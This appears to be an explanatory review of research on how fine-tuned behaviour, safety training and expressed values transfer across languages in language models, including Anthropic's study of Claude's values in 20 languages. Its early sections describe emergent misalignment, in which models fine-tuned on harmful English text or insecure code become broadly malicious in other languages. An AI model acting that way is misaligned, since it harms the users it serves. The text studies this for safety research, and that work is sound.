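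The model could instead have learned only the narrow task. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, 2026) found that models can learn this narrow solution, but only if the training also penalises changes to their other answers. General misalignment fits the training examples better, survives small disturbances better, and has more influence on how the model predicts ordinary pretraining text.

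Researchers usually measure the effect by asking open-ended questions and having another model score the answers. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), an answer counts only if it is misaligned, coherent and outside the subject of the fine-tuning data. For example, a bad answer to "How do I make a quick buck?" does not count if the model was trained on risky financial advice.

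The coherence requirement can distort comparisons between languages. Suppose 20% of a model's coherent answers are misaligned in both English and Yoruba, but 95% of its English answers are coherent and only 40% of its Yoruba answers are. Coherent, misaligned answers would then make up 19% of all its English answers and 8% of all its Yoruba answers. This would make misalignment seem to transfer weakly to Yoruba, even though the gap comes only from the difference in coherence.

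*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) warns that the usual misalignment rates also depend on the choice of questions, judge and cutoffs. The study measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately in eight models and found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently. One model could likewise have similar overall rates in two languages but behave very differently in each.

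### Harmful English training tested in eight languages

*Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment*, a 2026 workshop paper, tests whether emergent misalignment carries over from one language to others. The team, part of a research programme run by Cohere, used Cohere's family of small open models that cover about 70 languages, described in *Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned models of 3.35 billion parameters on harmful English text, then tested them in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba.

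The misalignment spread to every language, though unevenly. The team also found signs of a shared misalignment direction inside the network, and the spread was stronger in languages whose internal representations overlapped more with it. Cohere's *Tiny Aya in the wild* (2026) describes a separate project in which most sparse autoencoder features in Tiny Aya were shared across languages, so it is plausible that the misalignment spread by a common route.

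Researchers usually find such a direction with the difference-of-means method from the first section, comparing misaligned answers with aligned ones. Syed (2026) did this in four small models fine-tuned on insecure code. The direction separated misaligned from aligned activations with 99.6% accuracy at the final layer, and subtracting it reduced the unwanted code in other answers by 21 to 51 percentage points.

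Syed also tried to transfer directions from one model to another. The transferred directions suppressed the behaviour by up to 46 points, but they failed a control that used random directions. A large enough push in almost any direction can disrupt a behaviour, so a claim that a misalignment direction works across languages needs the same control in each language.

If the direction is shared, why would the misalignment spread unevenly? Low-rank fine-tuning, a cheap method that is enough to cause emergent misalignment, suggests one answer. It leaves a layer's original weights W alone and adds a small correction:

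h = W x + B A x

Here x is the layer's input and h is its output. In the smallest version, A turns x into a single number and B is one fixed vector. The correction can then only add more or less of B, so it acts like a steering vector whose strength depends on the input.

Suppose, with made-up values, that A gives 1.0 for a question in English, 0.8 for its Portuguese translation and 0.3 for its Yoruba one. B is 2 units long, and the assistant turns malicious once its activation has moved by more than 1 unit. The activation moves by 2.0 units in English, 1.6 in Portuguese and 0.6 in Yoruba, so the assistant turns malicious in English and Portuguese but stays harmless in Yoruba, although the direction is the same in all three. Sin and colleagues found that features are less active in languages with little data, which makes this kind of pattern more likely.

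Two studies of other kinds of transfer make it more plausible that overlap predicts the spread. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict how misaligned a model's answers to particular questions would become from its activations on those questions before the harmful training. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) studied models that learn a task from examples in the prompt in one language and are tested in another. How similarly a model arranged the same sentences in the two languages predicted success much better than the languages' linguistic similarity did, though the strength of the relationship varied by task and model.

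The relationship for misalignment is based on only eight languages. Excluding English leaves seven data points, and a correlation across seven points must exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Overlap may also be a proxy for fluency. Tiny Aya probably writes better Portuguese than Yoruba, and greater fluency would raise both the overlap and the share of answers that pass a coherence filter. Researchers could help separate the effects of overlap and fluency by adding the shared direction at equal strength in every language and counting misaligned answers only among coherent ones.

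### Extraversion in Korean and Chinese

Harmless traits can also carry over. The vectors in *Personality Vector* are differences between a model's weights, unlike persona vectors, which are directions in its activations. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on English dialogues that showed a high or low level of one of five personality traits, with 10,000 dialogues for each level. They then subtracted the original weights:

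φ(trait) = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(original)

A Korean version of the same Llama model also differs from the original by some vector φ(Korean). To combine them, the researchers added both to the original:

θ(merged) = θ(original) + 0.6 φ(Korean) + 1.4 φ(trait)

They also dropped random entries from the vectors and scaled up the rest, which reduces interference between them. Then they interviewed the models with a standard personality questionnaire, and a GPT model scored the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the extraversion scores. The English scores come from models fine-tuned directly on the dialogues, and the others come from merged models.

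| Model | No trait vector | High extraversion | Low extraversion | Gap between high and low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.80 | 4.48 | 1.95 | 2.53 |
| Korean | 3.15 | 4.44 | 3.00 | 1.44 |
| Chinese | 2.25 | 3.75 | 2.13 | 1.62 |

The gap in Korean is 57% of the English one, and the gap in Chinese is 64%. Almost all of it comes from the vector for high extraversion. The vector for low extraversion reduced the Korean score by only 0.15, compared with 0.85 in English. The Chinese model was already fairly introverted, so its score had less room to fall, but the Korean model started with a higher score than the English one.

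One possible reason is that the trait vectors overlap. Their cosine similarities with one another were above 0.3, and the researchers think they share general features of conversation and emotional expression. If these shared features make a model more outgoing, they would add to the effect of the high vector and work against the low one. But to explain the difference, they would have to do so more strongly in Korean than in English, and the researchers did not test this.

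All these models started from the same Llama weights, so the result suggests that the Korean and Chinese versions still use weights that influence extraversion in English.

### A Socratic persona in seven languages

Malíčková (2026), in *Behavioral Reprogramming of Open-Weights Models*, trained the same Llama model to act as a "Socratic" coach that replies with short questions. The first stage of training used 1,458 conversations, and the second used 440 pairs of answers to teach the model to prefer a brief question to a long, compliant reply. The model answered "I am very tired" with 93 words before the second stage and with "From what?" after it.

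The source language was Slovak, although the paper also calls the training conversations multilingual, so the other languages may not have been entirely new to the persona. Malíčková tested seven languages with only ten items in each:

| Language | Answers ending in a question mark | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 6 of 10 | 4.1 |
| English | 3 of 10 | 4.8 |
| French | 2 of 10 | 5.3 |
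| Italian | 1 of 10 | 5.1 |
| Slovak | 0 of 10 | 3.2 |
| German | 0 of 10 | 5.6 |
| Portuguese | 0 of 10 | 5.8 |

Slovak scored zero, so the zeros in German and Portuguese cannot show that the habit failed to transfer from Slovak. Malíčková attributes the low scores to complex word forms and to the model splitting text in some languages into many tokens. But Spanish and Portuguese, which are closely related and have similar grammar, scored at opposite ends of the range.

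Small samples could account for some of the differences. If the true rate in a language were 20%, there would still be about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of seeing no questions in ten items. The rates also depend on how questions are counted. When Malíčková counted a question anywhere in a conversation of several turns, the rate for German rose to nearly 48%, while the rate for Slovak reached only 6.9%.

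Brevity carried over much more reliably. The answers averaged under 6 words in every language, compared with more than 18 for the original model. A model can be brief in any language by stopping early, but to ask a fitting question it must understand the user and form the question correctly. The two halves of the persona may have transferred differently because brevity is easier. Brevity also has a drawback, as when the trained model answered "I feel like a burden to everyone" with "Who and what?"

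### What languages lose when they become more alike

If overlap helps training carry over, developers might try to increase it. Methods for doing this are called cross-lingual alignment, where "alignment" means bringing languages closer together inside the model and is unrelated to human values. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) tested four such methods on Gemma 12B in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic.

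They used two measures, each the change in a model's accuracy after applying the method:

- **Transfer** is the change on questions with the same answer everywhere, such as what percentage of the body is water. The questions come from Global MMLU, a multilingual test of academic and professional subjects.
- **Localization** is the change on questions with different answers in different places, such as the emergency number. These come from BLEND, a test of everyday cultural knowledge. The researchers removed phrases such as "in Greece", so the model had to infer the country from the language.

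A good method would raise both transfer and localization. Teaching the model to answer "911" in every language would lower localization, even if it improved transfer.

The most literal of the four methods brings activations for translated sentences together at a middle layer. For a sentence s and its translation t, it minimises

loss = −log [ e^cos(s, t) / Σ e^cos(s, b) ]

where the sum runs over all the sentences b in a training batch. The loss falls when s is closer to its own translation than to the other sentences. Another method, cross-lingual optimization, rewards the model for answering in the language of the question and penalises the same answer in the wrong language. The results for transfer were:

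| Method | Change in accuracy on universal questions |
|---|---|
| Bringing middle-layer activations together | +2.3 points |
| Cross-lingual optimization | +1.9 points |
| Training on translated instructions | +0.9 points |
| Steering towards English | +0.3 points |

All four methods reduced accuracy on the cultural questions. Cross-lingual optimization reduced it the most, by 3.4 points, which was more than it gained on the universal questions. Training on translated instructions reduced it the least.

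Three of the methods used training data made by translating English conversations into the other languages with Google Translate. Part of the loss could therefore come from the American or European content of those conversations. But steering towards English also lowered the cultural scores, and it involved no new training, so the training data cannot be the whole explanation.

Han and colleagues call the loss "cultural erasure", which may be too strong. The questions did not name a country, so a model that relied less on their language as a cue to the country would give more wrong answers even if it had lost no knowledge. Repeating the questions with the country named would show how much knowledge the model had lost. The difference matters in practice because naming the country in a prompt can help only if the model still has the relevant knowledge.

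The two goals also seem to depend on different parts of the network. Steering worked best for universal knowledge in the middle layers and for cultural knowledge in deeper ones. When Han and colleagues steered each at its own depth, both scores improved for every method, although some of the trade-off remained.

Emotions may involve a similar trade-off, though this study did not test them. Developers would want a model to refuse to help with fraud in every language, but they probably would not want it to expect everyone to feel guilty about not tipping. A method that makes Hindi activations more like English ones could transfer both the refusal and the expectation of guilt to Hindi.

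### Safety training mostly in English

The spread of misalignment from English to Yoruba shows that fine-tuning changed something the model uses in both languages. The assistant could still be a different character in each, because a single shared direction is enough for some transfer.

Good behaviour could also spread between languages by the same routes. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) identified a very small set of neurons that influence safety behaviour across languages. Suppressing them made models less safe in several languages at once, and strengthening them made models safer. But if safety training spreads as unevenly as emergent misalignment, training on English examples will improve safety much less in some languages than in others.

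*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that simple classifiers could separate safe from unsafe prompts in English, but harmful prompts in Hausa, Twi and Amharic generally formed their own clusters outside the region of unsafe English prompts. It concludes that the geometry of safety is mostly specific to each language.

A language adds a fixed offset to its activations, which could produce the same clusters. Hausa prompts would then fall on the wrong side of an English boundary even if the direction from harmless to harmful were parallel in the two languages, as refusal directions nearly are across 14 languages. Comparing harmful Hausa prompts with harmless ones would remove the offset. If the two groups still separated along the English direction, developers could fix a monitor by moving its threshold for Hausa. Otherwise, they would probably need Hausa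 training data.

More data in a language does not guarantee better protection. Koyejo tested 61 model configurations and found 22 that were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. Fine-tuning on new languages can also disrupt safety behaviour that models have already learned, according to 2025 work reviewed in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026). Developers who extend an English-trained model to Hausa should therefore test it again in both languages.

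A language with low overlap with English might be less affected by harmful English fine-tuning, but it might also benefit less from English safety training. Most users would be worse off overall, because they rely on a model's safety training but never use a maliciously fine-tuned version. Researchers could test both effects by repeating the Tiny Aya experiment with safety examples in place of harmful ones, and with Hindi or Yoruba as the training language. If overlap predicted how far the effects spread in each case, developers could measure overlap before safety training and collect more examples in the languages where English ones are likely to have the least effect.

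## The values Claude expresses in 20 languages

If training carries over unevenly between languages, the same assistant may treat people somewhat differently in Hindi and in English. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) compared 309,815 real conversations with Claude. Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigour in English and Russian, even after the researchers adjusted for what people were asking about. Anthropic does not yet know what causes these differences or how many of them it should correct.

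A value here is something a reply displays, such as encouragement or accuracy. The Week's *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* quotes Anthropic as saying that the study does not imply that Claude itself holds values. The results therefore describe Claude's behaviour, which could vary between languages whether or not the assistant persona inside the model does.

### From 3,307 values to four axes

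Anthropic's earlier study, *Values in the Wild* (2025), found 3,307 distinct values in Claude's replies. For the new study, the researchers grouped these by hand into 339 broader values. They then sampled conversations in which the user had given Claude a subjective task, such as advising on a new job. The sample covered three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, with about 5,160 conversations for each combination of model and language. Claude marked each value as present or absent in every conversation, and also recorded the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

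Next, the researchers looked for values that tend to appear together. Replies that Claude marked as "warm" were often also "encouraging" and "positive", and less often "rigorous" or "accurate", so these values form one axis. The table lists some of the values that define each axis, and the languages that Anthropic names at the two ends:

| Axis | Values at the first end | Values at the second end | Languages at the ends |
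|---|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. caution | Accommodation, respect for preferences | Responsible guidance, harm reduction | Arabic; English |
| Warmth vs. rigour | Positive framing, encouragement | Accuracy, transparency | Hindi and Arabic; English and Russian |
| Depth vs. brevity | Nuance, critical thinking | Brevity, compliance | English; Arabic |
| Candour vs. execution | Honesty, intellectual humility | Results orientation, optimisation | Dutch; Indonesian |

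When Claude is deferential, it goes along with what the user wants, and when it is cautious, it may warn of risks the user did not ask about. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude expressed warmth through polite language, humour and praise for the user's ideas. In English and Russian, it showed rigour by challenging assumptions, correcting details and asking for evidence. In a deep reply, Claude explains its reasoning, while in a brief one it does only what the user asked. In Dutch, it showed candour largely by admitting its own errors. When Claude leans towards execution, its answers are more polished and confident.

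The researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the user's values, and a simplified example shows what this does. Let the warmth axis count +1 for encouragement and −1 for accuracy. When people ask for comments on a poem, suppose 70% of replies are encouraging and 30% stress accuracy. A reply that is encouraging and does not stress accuracy then scores

(1 − 0.7) − (0 − 0.3) = 0.6

When people ask for comments on a contract, suppose the usual rates are 20% and 90%. A reply with the same labels now scores

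(1 − 0.2) − (0 − 0.9) = 1.7

because it is much warmer than one would expect for that task. So a language does not come out as warm just because its speakers bring more poems.

The four axes overlap. Accommodation and respect for preferences both contribute to deference and brevity, and transparency contributes to rigour and candour. Claude scores as most deferential and also briefest in Arabic, but these may partly be the same finding.

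The four axes capture about 15% of the variation that remains after the controls, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. If the 339 values were unrelated and varied equally, any four axes would capture about 4/339, or 1.2%, so the patterns are real. But the other 85% includes variation in every value that does not move with these groups, as well as labeling errors. For example, if Claude put more weight on family duty in Hindi than in English, the four axes might not show it.

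### Languages and models differ on different axes

Anthropic reports each model's average position in standard deviations (σ), where 1σ is the typical spread between conversations:

| Axis | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. caution | 0.14 to deference | 0.09 to deference | 0.24 to caution |
| Warmth vs. rigour | 0.17 to warmth | 0.10 to rigour | About 0.07 to rigour |
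| Depth vs. brevity | 0.14 to brevity | 0.08 to brevity | 0.23 to depth |

The 0.07 is calculated on the assumption that the three models' positions on an axis average about zero. They should, because each model supplied a third of the sample, and they do in the other two rows. The calculated value would make Opus 4.6 slightly more rigorous than Opus 4.7, although Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 as the most rigorous of the three.

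These differences are small. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are 0.38σ apart on deference and caution. If positions follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Differences between the three models account for only about 3% of the variation in replies along this axis.

Anthropic's text gives the languages at the extremes of each axis but not the distances between them. With about 15,500 conversations per language, the sampling error of each average is about 0.008σ, so even a gap of 0.03σ would be statistically clear. Hindi could therefore be near the top for warmth without being much warmer than the average language. Some accounts of the study overlook this. *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026), by a product manager who works on multilingual AI, says that in Indonesian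 Claude "just executes what you asked" without mentioning its uncertainty, but the study found only that Claude leans that way on average.

English and Arabic lean in opposite directions on all four axes. English has the same profile as Opus 4.7 (caution, rigour, depth and candour), but the differences between languages probably don't follow the same pattern as the differences between models. Languages vary most on warmth vs. rigour and candour vs. execution, while the three models are further apart on deference vs. caution (0.38σ) and depth vs. brevity (0.37σ) than on warmth vs. rigour (0.27σ).

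### One business plan in Hindi and in Russian

Anthropic illustrates the result with a hypothetical Hindi speaker and Russian speaker who each ask Claude, in their own language, to assess the same business plan. They may get different ideas of how good it is. Claude is more likely to tell the Russian speaker that the sales forecast needs evidence, and the Hindi speaker that the idea is promising. A language's average position cannot show whether the two speakers would actually get different assessments.

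A conversation moves towards warmth if Claude adds warmth, and also if it leaves out rigour. Count each warm remark as +1 and each rigorous one as −1:

| Reply | Warm remarks | Rigorous remarks | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Hindi, with added warmth | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Hindi, with less rigour | 2 | 1 | +1 |

If Claude's Hindi reply is only warmer, the Hindi speaker gets every objection that the Russian speaker gets, plus more praise. If the reply is less rigorous, it leaves out two of those objections, and the Hindi speaker may put money into a plan that the Russian speaker would have dropped. Anthropic notes that Claude can be both warm and rigorous in one conversation. Across the whole sample, more warmth tended to come with less rigour, but that trade-off doesn't necessarily explain the gap between two languages.

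Researchers could write business plans with known flaws, translate them and count how many flaws Claude points out in each language. If the counts were equal, Claude's responses would differ between languages mostly in tone.

A small shift in the average can also have a larger effect at the extremes. Suppose 10% of Russian replies are so encouraging that the reader overlooks a serious flaw. If Hindi replies were 0.3σ warmer (a made-up figure), about 16% of them would be that encouraging. Few users would notice, because hardly anyone asks the same question in two languages. As hilaryan points out, a company that sells one product built on a model in 30 markets could be selling 30 subtly different products, and tests in English would not reveal it.

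### Claude as the judge

Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models in the study, produced the labels. This is a bigger problem for comparing languages than for comparing models, because Sonnet may interpret some languages differently from others.

For example, suppose that 40% of replies are truly warm in both English and Hindi, and that the judge recognises 90% of them. It also wrongly marks some of the other replies as warm, 10% of them in English and 20% in Hindi. The share of replies with a "warmth" label would then be

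- English: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 42%
- Hindi: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 48%

For a yes-or-no label, a 6-point gap is about 0.12σ. This is as large as several of the models' leans, and it would come entirely from the judge.

Politeness could easily cause such errors. Hindi has several words for "you", and a respectful reply uses the formal one with matching verb forms. Arabic speakers often exchange blessings and good wishes where English speakers would just say "thanks". A judge that takes these forms as signs of affection will mistake what a native reader considers ordinary manners for warmth. Anthropic lists polite language among the behaviours for warmth in Hindi and Arabic, so misread politeness may well explain part of the result. It is a less convincing explanation for the humour and the praise of people's ideas.

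To check for bias, Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested 800 conversations translated into eight languages, The Decoder reports. This test is sensible because an unbiased judge should give a conversation and its translation the same labels. But a translated English reply may lack the courtesies that Claude adds when it writes in Hindi, and those courtesies might mislead the judge. Anthropic does not rule out some remaining bias.

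In the earlier study, human reviewers found that the values Claude extracted fitted the conversations 98.8% of the time. That is encouraging, but such a check is better at catching wrong labels than missing ones. The reviewers were also checking a different labelling task, in which Claude named the values it found instead of going through a fixed list.

Anthropic also argues that the method can be trusted because the profiles match the models' reputations. Users had complained that Opus 4.7 hedges, and Anthropic had described Sonnet 4.6 as warm at its release. The Decoder objects that a match with Anthropic's own descriptions is not an independent check. The users' comments are somewhat better evidence, but they concern differences between models, which a judge could identify correctly while misreading Hindi. The most useful check would be for native speakers to label a sample in each language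 without seeing Claude's labels.

### What the controls may miss

hilaryan argues that, because of the controls, the results cannot be explained by people asking different things in different languages. This goes too far. The controls remove only the differences that the task, topic and value labels record. Two requests for "career advice" can differ a great deal in how worried the writer sounds or how much detail they give. Claude also labelled the users' values, so a judge that misreads Hindi would make the control less accurate as well.

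Anthropic lists age, profession and region among the factors besides language that might affect the values Claude expresses. These factors probably differ between users of different languages. Many Indian users can write to Claude in either English or Hindi, and they may choose English for work and Hindi for personal matters. The same person might then get warmer replies in Hindi largely because of the subject matter.

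A controlled experiment avoids this problem by keeping the request the same. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as arranged marriage and authority at work. The prompts were in seven languages and presented the user as coming from one of ten countries. Ten dilemmas cannot represent the range of things people ask Claude as well as Anthropic's sample does. The best approach would combine the two by translating a few thousand real requests into all 20 languages and having Claude write a new answer to each version.

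### Suitable adaptation or uneven training?

If the differences are real, they could be good or bad. The favourable interpretation is that Claude adapts to how people talk in each language. A human adviser in Delhi would probably phrase criticism differently from one in Moscow, and a model that ignored this might seem rude in Hindi or evasive in Russian. hilaryan thinks that some of the warmth in Hindi and deference in Arabic may reflect real conversational norms, and that imposing English-style rigour on every language would also be a bias, and arguably a worse one.

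This reading can fit almost any result. The candour Anthropic describes in Dutch is Claude admitting its own mistakes. It looks like adaptation because Dutch people have a reputation for directness, but admitting one's own mistakes is not the same as being blunt with other people. If Indonesian had been the most candid language instead, someone could no doubt have explained it by a norm of modesty.

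Evidence from moral questions also suggests that variation between languages is not necessarily adaptation. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, compared a model's moral judgements in several languages with surveys of people's views. The judgements varied with the language but did not preserve the moral diversity found between countries. A model can be wrong about a country's moral views and still follow its manners, so this result does not show whether variation in warmth is adaptation.

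Models may also change their tone more than their opinions. According to the magazine The Argument, models give mostly the same liberal and secular answers to survey questions in every language tested. Han and Liu asked four models 260 survey questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and found that answers clustered more by language than by model. Both results can be true, since models with similar opinions could all shift a little in the same direction when the language changes.

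The unfavourable reading is that Claude's training works better in some languages than in others. *Claude's Constitution*, in which Anthropic sets out how it wants Claude to behave, acknowledges that training is difficult and that Claude may fall short of these aims. Anthropic suggests that training for consistent values may be more effective in languages with abundant data. If so, Arabic speakers may be getting fewer warnings about risks because Claude learned when to warn people mainly from English examples. This would fit Yoo and colleagues' finding that assistant axes are weaker in languages with less web text.

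Another finding about Claude's internal representations suggests the same thing. Sofroniew and colleagues found that post-training made the "playful" and "exuberant" vectors less active in Claude Sonnet 4.5, at least in English. If that training had less effect in Hindi and Arabic, Claude would remain more playful in those languages, and playfulness is one of the behaviours that contribute to its warmth in both.

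But the amount of data does not explain the whole pattern. Indonesian is at the execution end even though it is a high-resource language by its share of web pages, and Claude is more candid in Dutch than in English, which has far more text. The character training that distinguishes Opus 4.7 from the other two models is also unlikely to be the main cause, because languages vary least on the two axes where these models differ most. Comparing the three models cannot rule out the possibility that training they all share affected languages unevenly.

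Anthropic could test part of this with the conversations it already has. Opus 4.7 is 0.33σ more cautious than Opus 4.6 on average. If the training behind this difference transferred poorly from English to other languages, the gap should be larger in English than in Arabic. With about 5,160 conversations for each model in each language, Anthropic could detect a difference of roughly 0.06σ between the two gaps. If the gap were about the same in every language, uneven transfer of that training would be an unlikely cause.

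The kind of training text in each language may matter as well as the amount. Anthropic notes that professional writing may be overrepresented in some languages and may express different values from informal writing. If Claude learned Russian largely from technical articles and Hindi largely from social media, it could pick up a real style of Hindi but use it where it doesn't fit, such as in a review of a business plan. hilaryan similarly warns that the text developers happen to collect from the web doesn't always reflect a language's norms.

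### Which variation is desirable

Anthropic says it isn't yet sure how much of the variation is desirable. Its constitution names values such as warmth, caution and honesty but does not specify how they should vary between languages. The company thinks settling this would require weighing the views of the people who speak those languages. It also proposes asking users about their wellbeing and their trust in Claude, to see whether the differences affect either.

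Claude's behaviour in English is not a neutral standard for the other languages. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) gave Claude 55 questions from the World Values Survey and found that its answers were closest to those of people in Northern European and English-speaking countries. A better standard for Hindi would be what knowledgeable Hindi speakers write when they answer the same requests. If human advisers were warmer in Hindi than in Russian by about as much as Claude is, that would be good evidence that Claude is adapting suitably to the two languages.

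hilaryan wants people who live in the places concerned to help design such decisions and approve them. This is a reasonable demand, but Arabic is an official language in more than twenty countries, and a reply that seems courteous in Cairo may seem stiff or overfamiliar in Casablanca. Asking users which replies they like has a drawback too, because people in any language may prefer praise to criticism that would help them more.

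People would agree more easily on what should stay the same across languages than on what should vary. Hindi and Russian speakers may well want different amounts of praise, but hardly anyone would want Claude to leave out a serious risk because of the language they wrote in. By that standard, the lower caution in Arabic is more worrying than the greater warmth, even though the languages differ less in caution than in warmth.

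## Personality and value questionnaires given in several languages

Anthropic's study of real conversations had to correct for people asking Claude different things in different languages. A questionnaire avoids this problem because it uses translations of the same items. *Cultural bias or universal traits?*, a 2026 study in *Royal Society Open Science*, gave five chatbots a personality test in English and Chinese. Their scores changed with the language, but two chatbots' scores moved in opposite directions on the same trait. However, a questionnaire records how a model describes itself, which may differ from how it treats users.

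### Opposite shifts in openness

Psychologists often describe personality with five broad traits, the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The Big Five Inventory-2 has 60 statements, 12 for each trait, and people rate their agreement with each from 1 to 5. Half of the statements for each trait are reversed, so agreeing with them lowers the score. An answer of x to a reversed statement counts as 6 − x, and the trait score is the average of all 12 answers.

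Researchers in China gave this test to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Le Chat, 30 times in each language, according to PCWPlus' *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak*, a Hungarian news article. Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, also took it in French. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores may not hold for current ones. Two of the models had these scores for openness:

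| Model | Developer's country | English | Chinese | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | United States | 4.74 | 4.03 | −0.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 4.38 | 4.81 | +0.43 |

If answering in Chinese simply made models describe themselves as less open, both scores would have fallen. If only the developer's country mattered, each model would have scored the same in both languages. Adding the two effects together does not help either. Suppose

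score = baseline + language effect + developer effect

The two models' scores change between languages by amounts that differ by 1.14 points, on a scale that spans only 4 points. A developer effect that is the same in both languages can't explain this difference, because it cancels when we subtract a model's score in one language from its score in the other.

The four numbers do fit another pattern, in which each model describes itself as more open in its developer's main language. PCWPlus reports that the models generally presented themselves as cooperative, reliable and emotionally stable, and that this may partly result from the developers' alignment and safety training. If that training is more thorough in the developer's own language, the self-description could be more flattering there. This is a guess based on two models that PCWPlus probably chose for their sharp contrast. If it is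 right, Gemini should score higher on openness in English, Ernie in Chinese and Le Chat in French, and conscientiousness and agreeableness should show the same pattern.

The models did not closely match human samples from their developers' countries either, which is further reason to doubt that a chatbot simply takes on the average personality of the country where it was made.

### Translation and response style

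A translated item may be easier or harder to agree with than the original. "I am original" might sound like a plain description in one language and like boasting in another. Discover's *Tests For the ‘Big Five’ Personality Traits Don’t Hold Up* reports that Big Five tests are less reliable in much of the world even when people take them, partly for cultural reasons.

Translation could explain either shift in openness alone, but it does not easily explain both, because they go in opposite directions. Suppose the Chinese wording lowers every score by 0.3 points. Correcting for this changes ChatGPT-4o's shift from −0.71 to −0.41 and DeepSeek's from +0.43 to +0.73, but the gap between them remains 1.14. The difference between the two models is therefore better evidence than either shift alone, provided both models understand the Chinese items the same way.

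Response style, such as how readily a respondent uses the ends of a scale, is harder to rule out. ChatGPT-4o's drop of 0.71 points adds up to about 8.5 points over 12 items. Moving one step towards the middle on eight or nine of them, for instance from "agree strongly" to "agree a little", would produce a drop of that size. The reversed items protect against a tendency to agree with everything, which raises half of the scores and lowers the other half, but they don't protect against a tendency to avoid the ends of the scale.

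Scores on the other four traits would help explain the change in openness. If ChatGPT-4o's Chinese scores were closer to 3 on every trait, response style would be the simplest explanation. If only openness changed, the difference would have more to do with that trait. The 30 repetitions show that a model answers consistently, but not why. They also reuse the same 12 openness items, so they do not average out a bad translation.

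Giving a model the whole questionnaire at once also skews its answers, according to *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge. A run of "agree" answers can make another "agree" more likely, so a small difference in the first few translated items could spread through the rest of the test.

### Bilingual people and multilingual models

People's answers to personality questionnaires also change with the language. In 2006, Nairán Ramírez-Esparza and colleagues found that Spanish–English bilinguals scored higher on extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness in English than in Spanish. Americans who spoke only English scored higher on the same traits than Mexicans who spoke only Spanish. Psychologists call this cultural frame switching, in which a language brings to mind the culture where a person uses it and that culture's ways of behaving.

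Biased translation could produce the same pattern. If the Spanish version of an item were harder to agree with, both the Mexicans and the bilinguals answering in Spanish would score lower on it. Observing people directly avoids this problem. Scientific American's *Polyglots Might Have Multiple Personalities* describes a study in Hong Kong in which Chinese students fluent in English appeared more assertive, extraverted and open to new experiences when they used English. This is some evidence that, in people, the shift is not only due to the wording of the test.

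*ChatGPT changes its personality in response to the language used* applies the idea of frame switching to ChatGPT. Researchers at the Catalan university UOC found that the model's personality scores varied between languages, and also between English-speaking countries, where it adopted national stereotypes. The second result is useful because translation cannot explain a difference between two prompts in English.

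If models switched frames as bilinguals do, different models should shift in the same direction when the language changes from English to Chinese. ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek did not shift in the same direction on openness. The two models may have learned different frames from different Chinese texts, but then the frames would depend on each model's training data as much as on Chinese culture, and the comparison with bilinguals would no longer predict much.

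In *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) tested GPT on two constructs from cultural psychology. In Chinese, its answers were more interdependent (giving more weight to relationships and groups) and more holistic (paying more attention to context). In English, they were more independent and analytic. When asked in English to take the role of a Chinese person, GPT gave answers closer to its Chinese ones, according to MIT Sloan, the researchers' business school. The language of the prompt may therefore act partly as a hint about whom the model should sound like.

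*The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs* (2025) disputes this result. It repeats the tests of social orientation with 60 items instead of the original 21 and adds alternative prompt framings. The number of items matters because a few unusual translations can shift the average more on a short scale. If 3 items each shift by 2 points on a seven-point scale and the rest do not move, the average shifts by about 0.29 with 21 items and 0.10 with 60.

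A model can also reproduce a cultural difference on request without showing it in its default answers. *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality* (2023) used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to simulate 8,000 participants, who answered a ten-item personality test as Americans or South Koreans, in English or Korean. GPT-4 reproduced the known differences between the two countries on all five traits. But its average ratings were too high, and its simulated participants varied less than real people. Its answers also fitted the five-trait structure less well than real people's, so the scores may not measure quite the same things as they do in people.

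### Scores for sensitive topics

In *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, Labat and colleagues (2026) ask whether a language model answering a questionnaire about values is a polyglot, which would give the same answer in every language, or a "multitude", which would answer as if it contained a separate monolingual model for each language.

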